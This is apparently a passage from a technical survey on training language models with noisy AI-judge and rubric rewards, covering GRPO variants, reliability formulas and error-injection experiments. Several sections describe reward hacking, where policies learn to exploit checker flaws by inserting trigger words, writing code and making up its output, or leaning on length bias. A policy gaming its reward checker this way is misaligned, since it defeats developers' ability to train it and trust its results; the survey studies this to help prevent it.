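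A hard constraint prevents this by giving zero reward to any rollout that fails a mandatory criterion. It works only if there are few such criteria and the policy usually meets them. Tyagi and colleagues tried an all-or-nothing reward for meeting every required criterion, and the trained policies stayed within 0.2 points of the untrained ones, probably because most groups had no successful rollout. Hard constraints also make judge errors more harmful. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that rollouts meet, five mandatory criteria would give zero reward to about 5% of faultless rollouts. In a group of eight equally good rollouts, one such error would give the affected rollout an advantage of −2.65. It therefore makes sense to use extra judge calls on mandatory criteria.

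A developer who drops criteria to save money can check them again later. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while preserving the requirements of the initial rubric. It is cheaper to judge the dropped criteria on a random sample of new rollouts. If 2% of rollouts violate a requirement, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation, though the judge still has to recognize it.

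Re-checking can't reveal a requirement that is missing from the rubric. Yang and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and earns full marks because the rubric checks only the name. Their method uses a language model to search for bad answers that meet every criterion, then revises the rubric so that each one loses points. It reached 91.6% on the safety pairs and 77.1% on average, both the highest among the methods they compared.

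## Theory of policy training with noisy rewards

No choice of judges or criteria removes all the error from a rubric reward. The effect of the remaining error on the policy depends on how the training method turns rewards into updates and on whether the error is related to the content of the rollouts.

### From reward error to update error

For every rollout there is a direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would make that rollout more likely. A training update adds up these directions, each multiplied by the rollout's advantage. In Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division by the standard deviation, it is

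update = average of (reward − group mean) × direction

If the reward is a rollout's true quality plus an error that averages zero for every rollout, then the error times the rollout's update direction also averages zero. The average update is therefore the same as with a perfect judge. Each individual update still includes the errors of its own rollouts, which add variance proportional to σ²(δ) and inversely proportional to the number of rollouts.

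Policy updates are noisy even with a perfect judge, because each uses only a sample of the answers the policy could have written. If the rollouts' gradient directions are roughly unrelated to their rewards, judge error multiplies this sampling variance by 1/Eρ². N rollouts scored with reliability Eρ² therefore give about as precise an update as N × Eρ² rollouts scored perfectly. In the invented example, where reliability is 0.58, a batch of 512 rollouts is equivalent to about 300 perfectly scored ones.

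### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which includes the error. A rollout's average advantage is therefore √Eρ² times its error-free value, or 0.76 times in the example. The advantages in a group always have a variance of 1, of which roughly Eρ² is signal and the rest is error. If all the rollouts are equally good, all of that variance is error, and the policy gets an uninformative update of the usual size.

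Without the division, such a group would still have some influence, but less. In the example, its advantages would have a typical size of 0.17, compared with 0.26 in an ordinary group.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the same argument and tests it on Llama 3.1 8B, using scores from a reward model trained to predict human preferences. Dropping the division raised the policy's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing tasks. It made little difference on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter policy scored about the same on school mathematics with Dr. GRPO (52.9% and 54.4% in two runs) as with standard GRPO (52.6%), though after only 80 training steps.

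Yes-no rewards show the problem most clearly, because the size of an advantage depends only on how many rollouts the judge accepts. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a single accepted rollout in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, whether the policy reasoned its way to the answer or guessed. A single rollout accepted by mistake gets the same advantage. If the policy can't solve a problem and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of its attempts, about a quarter of the groups will contain exactly one wrongly accepted rollout.

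A developer can also skip groups whose rewards hardly vary. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) ranks task prompts by the variance of their rewards and trains only on those with the highest variance, which improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. This filter is less reliable with an AI judge, because inconsistent scoring can by itself give a group high variance.

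### How often an advantage has the right sign

Lulu Zheng and colleagues derive a formula in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* that connects reliability to training. An advantage has the wrong sign if the error in a rollout's distance from the group mean is opposite to the true distance and larger. After subtraction of the group mean, this error has a variance of σ²(δ) × (1 − 1/n). For a rollout whose true quality is one standard deviation from the mean,

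P(right sign) = Φ(√(Eρ² / (1 − Eρ²)) / √(1 − 1/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that the errors are normally distributed, independent between rollouts and equally variable. The table gives the results for groups of eight. The last column averages over all rollouts, on the further assumption that true quality is normally distributed, which gives ½ + arcsin(√Eρ²)/π.

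| Eρ² | One SD from the mean | Half an SD from the mean | All rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

A coin toss would get the sign of the advantage right with probability 0.50, so at a reliability of 0.2 the sign is not much more accurate than chance for most rollouts. But the wrong signs do less damage than one would expect from their number, because they mostly affect rollouts near the mean, where advantages are small.

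Zheng and colleagues call the formula a best case, partly because errors may be correlated between rollouts for the same task prompt. An error that shifts the rewards of the whole group equally cancels out, so the correlation does harm only if some of the rollouts share an error and others don't, for example if the judge gives long rollouts a bonus.

Errors can also affect a whole group without shifting all its rewards equally. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyzes this type of error. For example, if a judge reverses every verdict in a group, every advantage changes sign.

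### Yes-no rewards

A yes-no reward can't have errors that average zero for every rollout, because a judge can only underrate a correct answer and overrate a wrong one. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, work out this case. Let FP be the probability that the judge accepts a wrong answer and FN the probability that it rejects a correct one. Correct answers then have an average reward of 1 − FN and wrong answers an average of FP. The gap between them, which would be 1 with a perfect judge, is

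retention factor = 1 − FP − FN

Subtracting the group mean leaves only this gap, so the average Dr. GRPO update for each task prompt keeps its direction, and its size is multiplied by the retention factor. For the judge in Louis Zhu's test, the factor is 1 − 0.104 − 0.001 = 0.895.

Standard GRPO also divides by the observed standard deviation. If a share q of the rollouts is correct, the observed variance is

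(1 − FP − FN)² × q(1 − q) + q × FN(1 − FN) + (1 − q) × FP(1 − FP)

The first term is signal and the other two are error. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the update shrinks by the retention factor times the ratio of true to observed standard deviation. This product is the correlation between the verdict and the truth, so it equals √Eρ², the same shrinkage as before.

Each criterion in a rubric has its own retention factor, so the judge's errors change the criteria's relative weights. If the judge wrongly credits 30% of the acidosis answers that lack the warning and misses the warning in 10% of those that include it, the factor is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. The warning's weight of 0.9 then acts like 0.54, which is less than the 0.7 of an Important criterion that the judge checks without error. Dividing by the standard deviation can't undo this, because it rescales all the criteria by the same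 factor.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the two error rates, a simple formula makes the reward right on average:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

Correcting the reward by shifting and rescaling it has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the mean cancels the shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect judge's rewards would have, which they get by subtracting the error variance from the observed variance. In Dr. GRPO the corrected reward is enough, because that method does not divide by the standard deviation.

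Tests of the method used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two reward models as judges. To estimate the judges' error rates, a fifth of the problems were set aside and numbers were altered in half of the correct answers. The first judge, a Llama model, accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of the correct ones. The second, AceMath, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

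| Policy | Judge | Method | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama | Dr. GRPO | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | Dr. GRPO | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama | Dr. GRPO | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AceMath | Dr. GRPO | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama | GRPO | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | GRPO | 72.4% | 75.2% |

Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, but the smaller gains may be partly chance. The researchers also ran standard GRPO with the corrected reward and the ordinary division, which by their own argument should leave every advantage unchanged. But accuracy fell by 3.7 points with the Llama judge and rose by 0.8 with AceMath. They take the fall as evidence that the correction needs both parts, but it looks more like variation between runs.

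It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from dealing with noise. The experiments used the same pair of error rates for all task prompts, so in Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 2.2 for the Llama judge and 1.7 for AceMath. This removes no errors and only gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which holds the policy close to its starting point. A developer might get the same benefit by weakening the penalty. In some runs with artificial errors, the corrected policy beat one trained without errors. A restored gradient can't explain that result, but the extra weight on the reward might.

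The retention factor also did not predict which judge was better for training. It was 0.46 for the Llama judge and 0.59 for AceMath, yet the uncorrected policies did better with the Llama judge in all three pairs. Error rates on altered answers may differ from those on real rollouts, and real errors are not purely random.

### When learning slows and when it reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether noise changes where training ends up or only how fast it gets there. Their model sorts the answers to a task prompt into correct and wrong ones. In its simplest form, the share b of wrong answers changes at the rate

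−η × (retention factor / SD of rewards) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything except the retention factor is positive, so its sign decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, the policy drifts, and below zero the wrong answers take over.

The threshold lies at FP + FN = 1. Randomness alone can't push a judge past it, because a judge that ignores the answer and tosses a coin has a retention factor of zero. Reversal requires the judge to accept wrong answers more often than correct ones. That would be strange across all task prompts but is quite possible on a single one, for example if the judge believes that the acidosis patient should get all 780 milliequivalents.

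To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They added random errors to the test results. Before training, the policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Retention factor | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
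| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The reversal happened where the model predicts it. The two rows at 0.3 differ because the standard deviation of the rewards matters too. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, wrongly accepting 70% of the many failures makes the rewards vary far more than wrongly rejecting 70% of the few successes. The equation therefore predicts that the policy learns about 2.3 times as fast with the wrong rejections as with the wrong acceptances.

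Late in training the advantage reverses, and the policy improves faster under a judge that never rejects a correct answer. With such a judge, the rewards vary less as the policy improves, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the few remaining differences. The share of wrong answers then falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time. If the judge rejects some correct answers, the standard deviation stays large and the share falls only in inverse proportion to training time, so reducing it tenfold means multiplying the training time by ten instead of about three.

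The model predicts the same final accuracy for any positive retention factor. The experiment doesn't test this, since it stopped after two passes through the data with the policies still far apart. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With one, training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull of the penalty, so a weaker push leads to a lower final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result. Most developers have a limited budget and many use a penalty, so noise can lower their final accuracy as well as slow their training.

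### Errors that depend on the rollout

All of this changes if the error depends on something the policy can control. Suppose the judge adds a small bonus for length. The bonus times the direction no longer averages zero, because the directions that make long rollouts more likely get the bonus more often. The average update becomes

update for quality + bonus × update for length

More data makes a consistent bias larger relative to the random error. In the invented example, the random error has a standard deviation of 0.17. If the judge also adds a bonus of 0.02 for each standard deviation of length, the bonus accounts for little more than 1% of the error variance, and nobody would notice it in a single group. But random error changes the apparent reward for length by only about 0.0075 over a batch of 512 rollouts, and by 0.00075 over a hundred such batches, when the bonus is about 27 times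 as large as the effect of random error.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, conclude that the kind of error affects training more than its frequency does. Random errors mainly slow learning, but wrong acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger may cause collapse even if they are rare at first. For this to happen, the policy must occasionally produce the trigger, since training can only reinforce what appears in the rollouts. A retention factor averaged over all answers misses such errors. For example, a judge that is right 99% of the time but accepts any answer containing a certain phrase has an excellent retention factor until the policy starts using the phrase.

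### Why reliability falls during training

Training tends to make a policy's rollouts more alike. This range restriction lowers reliability even if the judge doesn't change. The table shows the invented example with groups of eight as the true differences shrink and the error variance stays at 0.029.

| SD of true quality, compared with the start | Eρ² | Right sign, one SD from the mean | Right sign, all rollouts |
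|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The reliability of yes-no rewards also falls once the policy gets most answers right. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, reliability is 0.49 when the policy succeeds half the time, 0.31 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.05 when it succeeds 99% of the time. Reliability is also low at the start of training if the policy rarely succeeds.

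Reliability may fall just because there is little left to learn on a task prompt, but standard GRPO keeps the updates at full size, so the policy keeps moving at random. Systematic errors also gain influence, so a bias that was harmless early in training can steer the policy later. When true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance from the length bonus of 0.02 is 1% of the variance in quality. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.05 and lengths vary as much as before, it is 16%.

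The error rates may also change during training. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without reference answers, caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. This compares different models rather than stages of training, but a verifier could also catch fewer wrong answers if the policy learns to write more convincing ones.

### More rollouts, task prompts or judge calls

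A developer with money to spend can write more rollouts per task prompt, use more task prompts, or judge each rollout more often. For an unnormalized update, the variance has three parts:

variance = between task prompts / m + sampling / (m × n) + judge error / (m × n × calls)

Here m is the number of task prompts in the batch and n is the number of rollouts for each. More task prompts reduce all three parts, more rollouts reduce the last two, and more judge calls reduce only the last. A D-study follows the same pattern, but the target here is the update rather than the score of a single rollout.

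In the invented example, three judges instead of one raise Eρ² from 0.58 to 0.73, which is worth about 26% more rollouts. Once the rollouts differ only half as much, the same change is worth 58% more. The best number of judgments per rollout depends on the costs:

judgments = √(cost of a rollout / cost of a judgment × (1 − Eρ²) / Eρ²)

If generating a rollout costs four times as much as judging it once, the formula gives two judgments per rollout when a single judgment has a reliability of 0.5, and four when the reliability is 0.2. If the costs are equal, these numbers fall to one and two. The formula assumes that the judgments' errors are independent, so it suits judgments by different models better than repeated judgments by one model.

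For a fixed number of rollouts, spreading them over more task prompts is usually better. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound that strongly favours this when all rollouts take the same compute. When a new task prompt takes a lot of compute to process, for example because it includes a long document, the best number of rollouts per prompt grows as the two-thirds power of the ratio between that compute and the compute for one more rollout, so an eightfold ratio calls for four times as many. GRPO needs larger groups than such a bound suggests, because a group of one always has an advantage of zero. A group of n provides about as much information as n − 1 rollouts, so a group of two loses half the information and a group of eight loses an eighth.

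Extra rollouts also help more on some task prompts than on others. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that extra rollouts on nearly solved problems mostly repeat correct solutions, while on harder ones they reduce noise. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) accounts for reward variance when dividing rollouts among task prompts. With an AI judge, a developer should first subtract the judge's estimated error variance from the reward variance, or the extra rollouts may go to the prompts on which the judge is most erratic. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among answers. In that setting, the answers that the judge scores most erratically should get more calls, because repeated calls can average out the noise.

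These comparisons count only random error. Extra rollouts and task prompts don't reduce a judge's bias, so a second judge from another model family may be worth adding even when the variance formula favours more rollouts.

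## Training runs with errors added on purpose

The most direct way to learn how reward errors affect training is to add some. Researchers choose a task on which a program can check answers almost perfectly, corrupt the program's verdicts at a known rate during training, and score the trained policy with the uncorrupted program. If the runs differ only in these errors, the errors must have caused any accuracy gap beyond the usual variation between runs. Rad and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. Later experiments also vary the pattern of the errors, which matters at least as much as the rate.

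### Four ways to corrupt test results

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. A unit test runs the policy's code on one input and checks the output, so three tests resemble a rubric of three yes-no criteria. The reward is the share of tests passed. A reply without a code block gets −0.25, and the researchers never added errors to this penalty. They trained mainly Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 problems, with groups of 16 rollouts and no KL penalty, and measured the reward on 90 other problems.

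They reversed test results with a fixed probability, in four patterns. The table gives the final reward at a probability of 10%.

| Results reversed together | Similar judge error | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no errors) | – | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole group | Ranks all the rollouts backwards | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all rollouts | Misreads one criterion throughout | 0.881 | 0.869 |
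| All tests, for one rollout | Misreads one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | Unrelated slips | 0.852 | 0.864 |

The last three rows come from only one or two runs per policy, so their exact order is uncertain. Still, errors that affected a whole group did less harm overall than errors that differed between rollouts. This is probably partly because a group-wide error causes no update when all 16 rollouts pass every test, since it leaves them equal. In the same case, separate errors at a 10% rate would almost always make some rollouts look worse and produce a full-sized update. Such groups become more common as the policy improves.

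The researchers tested whole-group reversals most thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each rate. Each figure is the average of two evaluations near the end of training.

| Groups reversed | Reward | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
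| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The untrained policy scored 0.487, so the policy trained with 40% of groups reversed still learned a great deal. One reason is that each problem came up about 33 times in a run, and the researchers drew new errors each time. At a rate of 30%, reversed groups would therefore outnumber correct ones for only about 1% of problems.

A small check on the GPQA science questions gave a similar result. Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.600 without errors, 0.604 with 5% of groups reversed and 0.603 with 30% reversed, but each figure comes from a single run.

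### The grid of error rates

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, setting each to 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% or 50%, which gave 25 combinations. The peak reward was 0.892 when both rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. Without errors, the average peak was 0.900.

A peak is the highest score from many evaluations on the same 90 problems, so chance biases it upward and it doesn't reflect later declines. In the main experiment, with half of all groups reversed, the peak averaged 0.599, but the score near the end averaged 0.355. The 0.781 in the grid therefore doesn't show how well that policy scored at the end of training. Some of that score may also come from the penalty for missing code, which was not corrupted and still taught the policy to submit a program.

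Every combination used the same random seed, so the grid has no direct measure of chance variation. Comparing runs that swap the false negative and false positive rates gives an indirect one. For each group, the training code randomly decided whether to turn every pass into a fail and, separately, whether to turn every fail into a pass. If it did only one of these, all the rollouts got the same reward and the advantages were zero. If it did both, the ranking reversed. Swapping the two rates therefore makes practically no difference to the advantages, so 15% false negatives with 50% false positives should work as well as 50% false negatives with 15% false positives.

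The ten pairs of swapped settings differed by 0.013 on average and by up to 0.026, which must be due to chance. The drop from 0.892 to 0.869 is within this range, but the drop to 0.781 is far outside it. The same symmetry means that the grid can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* acknowledges.

### From an error rate to a reliability

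An injected error rate isn't a reliability coefficient, but for yes-no rewards with independent errors it is easy to convert if the pass rate q, the share of rollouts that are correct, is known. The reliability is the signal's share of the observed variance:

Eρ² = (1 − FP − FN)² × q(1 − q) / (Q(1 − Q))

Here Q is the share of rollouts that the corrupted checker accepts. Rad and colleagues give it as FP + (1 − FP − FN) × q. With 10% false positives, no false negatives and a pass rate q of 10%, Q is 0.19 and Eρ² is 0.81 × 0.09 / (0.19 × 0.81), or 0.47.

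| Pass rate | 10% false positives | 10% false negatives | 10% of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The same 10% error rate can thus mean a reliability of 0.47 or 0.89, depending on the pass rate.

Whole-group reversals are an exception. Two independent scorings of a group either agree completely or are exact opposites, so the reliability is (1 − 2p)² at any pass rate, where p is the probability of a reversal. The reliability is 0.64 when p is 10%, 0.36 at 20% and 0.16 at 30%. Even at 0.16, a policy can apparently lose as little as two points if the errors are new each time.

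### False positives against false negatives

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude from Rad and colleagues' Python experiment that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same retention factor.

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how errors in the reward affect GRPO and VEPO. VEPO, the main subject of their paper *The Illusion of Diversity*, is a method that encourages a policy to find varied correct solutions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using groups of eight, and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks and three runs.

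| Errors added | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| 5% false negatives | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| 10% false negatives | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| 5% false positives | 47.6% | 49.6% |
| 10% false positives | 46.8% | 48.8% |

GRPO runs without added errors had a standard deviation of 0.46 points, so the losses from false negatives could be chance. The 1.6-point loss from 10% false positives probably isn't, and the losses are in the same order for both methods.

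The pass rate may explain this order, as in the experiment of Rad and colleagues. In the VEPO runs without added errors, about 29% of rollouts were correct in the first third of training and 45% in the last. At a pass rate of 30%, the formula gives a reliability of 0.73 with 10% false positives and 0.86 with 10% false negatives. On task prompts that a policy usually solves, reliability is higher with false positives than with the same rate of false negatives. The average pass rates are only a rough guide, since pass rates vary a lot between prompts.

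False negatives also harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which correcting a rule-based checker's wrong rejections raised accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. They also note a disagreement about whether developers should prioritize precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) or the retention factor. They attribute the advice to prioritize precision to *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, but the revised version of that paper says its experiments don't establish such a preference.

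### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Some policies tolerate random reward errors better than others. Gupta and Joshi review experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so there is little evidence about other model families.

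The survey takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They trained two small policies to add and subtract decimals, adding one flaw per run to a correct checker. With the unmodified checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Flaw in the checker | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
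| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stalls below full accuracy |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below full accuracy |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

The policies could still train despite wrong rejections because they could learn to avoid them. For example, the Qwen policy switched to Chinese when the checker rejected English. Wrong acceptances, however, removed the incentive to improve, and under the rule that accepted near misses, almost every rollout was earning full reward by about step 50.

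The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of ordinary arithmetic. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage a correct checker would give to rollouts containing the trigger. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau.

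The checker's initial error rate predicted the training outcome poorly. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but training went worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Using a correct checker at every tenth step prevented most of the loss from plateaus, but preventing collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

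### How a judge's errors differ

These experiments can show whether errors harm learning and at what error rate learning starts to fail, because the researchers know which verdicts are wrong and can change the rate while keeping everything else the same. Their weakness is that the researchers have to choose the pattern of errors, and they usually reverse verdicts independently of one another. An AI judge's errors instead cluster within answers and on particular criteria, as in Louis Zhu's test, and may also depend on style and topic.

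Even simple answer-checking programs make clustered errors. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so by the formula that Kohli used for judges, eight answers gave about as much information on the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between problems, which Xin did not separate out.

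Errors that cluster within a group aren't always worse for GRPO. If a checker rejects every correct answer in a group, the rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from that group but isn't trained in the wrong direction. A bigger concern is that a real checker will probably repeat its mistake when the same problem comes up again. Unlike the whole-group reversals on MBPP, a judge's misunderstanding of a topic would not average out over repeated encounters.

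Errors that stay the same can do lasting damage without any trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, who replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random errors did not help, even when it used the true error rates.

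*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also includes two runs with real judges, which predicted whether each unit test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, below the average peak of 0.817 with 40% of groups reversed. The small judge recognized more than 90% of the passing results but also accepted many failing ones, and the rewards it gave kept rising while the policy's true performance fell. One run per judge isn't enough to determine which kind of error was responsible.

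A more realistic experiment would first measure a rubric judge's errors by criterion, topic and style on labelled rollouts. Researchers would then add errors with the same pattern to the rewards on a task that has a correct checker, repeating each error whenever the same kind of answer appeared. They could change one part of the pattern at a time to find out which errors a developer most needs to remove.

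## Training runs that compare judges

Experiments with added errors show how known errors affect a policy. To find out how a real judge's errors affect it, researchers train the same policy several times with different judges or scoring formats and compare the resulting policies. These comparisons are hard to interpret because changing the judge alters severity, bias, ties and chance variation all at once.

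### Five judges with the same rubrics

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight task prompts per step, groups of eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty.

The medical policies then answered the 3,931 English task prompts in HealthBench, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Because GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade most of the answers.

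| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |

The best and worst judges differ by 0.043, about half the gain from training with the best judge. The two leading judges, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, look equal when GPT-4o-mini grades, but DeepSeek is clearly ahead when GLM grades, so GPT-4o-mini may have overrated the policy trained with its rewards.

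A more expensive judge did not help. Judging with GPT-4o cost $18.42 per run, compared with about $1 for GPT-4o-mini. The policy trained with GPT-4o scored 0.335, or 0.285 when GLM graded it.

The judges ranked differently on science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, mean accuracy over five training runs per judge ranged from 0.345 to 0.406, and DeepSeek went from one of the best judges to the worst. The researchers also tested one policy per judge with the answer options in ten different orders. Accuracy then ranged only from 0.361 to 0.384, and the untrained model scored 0.370, so the choice of judge may have mattered little on this test.

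### Averaging ratings and dropping disagreements

Michael Liu and colleagues next trained policies with two judges at a time. The simplest method averages the two ratings. A second method also drops a rollout if the ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale, which is 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The training code replaces the dropped rollout's reward with the average reward of the remaining rollouts in its group, so its advantage is zero.

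A third method gives more weight to the more confident judge. It reads the probability that the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, and calculates the expected rating and its variance:

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

Suppose one judge puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on 5, while the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, and their confidences are 0.92 and 0.50. The confidence-weighted average is 3.71, compared with a plain average of 3.55.

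| Judges | How ratings are combined | All rollouts kept | Disagreements dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Plain average | – | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone (0.338). Dropping disagreements raised the score above DeepSeek's, and combining dropping with confidence weights gave the best policy. That policy also came first when GLM graded, at 0.355, but the plain average with dropping scored 0.322, below DeepSeek alone at 0.332. With the other pair of judges, a plain average with dropping scored 0.295, well below either judge alone.

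The results for different thresholds suggest that chance plays a large part. On a subset of 1,000 task prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of rollouts dropped, 0.330 with 5%, 0.301 with 9% and 0.251 with 14%. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% should lower the score by four points when dropping 5% raises it by almost two. More likely, separate training runs differ by several points by chance. The published HealthBench intervals don't cover this variation, because they come from resampling the test prompts.

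Dropping also did little on its own. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only detected disagreements, the policy scored 0.342, compared with 0.339 without dropping.

### Why averaging fell short of a D-study's forecast

Training on the average of two judges' rewards produced a worse policy than training on one of the judges alone, even though a D-study forecasts that a second judge will make rewards more reliable. There are several possible explanations, but nobody has estimated variance components for these judges.

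A D-study treats judges as interchangeable draws from one population and forecasts a panel's gain over a typical judge. The panel can still do worse than its best member. If two judges respond equally to true quality and have independent errors with variances v₁ and v₂, the error variance of their average is (v₁ + v₂)/4, which is lower than v₁ only if v₂ is less than three times v₁. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found for nine judges, v₂ must be less than about 1.9 times v₁. Adding a much noisier judge therefore makes the reward worse, as adding a second model did for the emails in the study by Song and colleagues.

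The forecast is also about the reward rather than the policy. In the invented example, adding a second judge raises Eρ² from 0.58 to 0.69. According to the theory of noisy rewards, this has about the same effect as using 18% more rollouts, and a comparison of single runs might not detect it. If one judge has a bias that the other lacks, averaging their scores only halves the bias, and the policy can still learn to exploit what remains.

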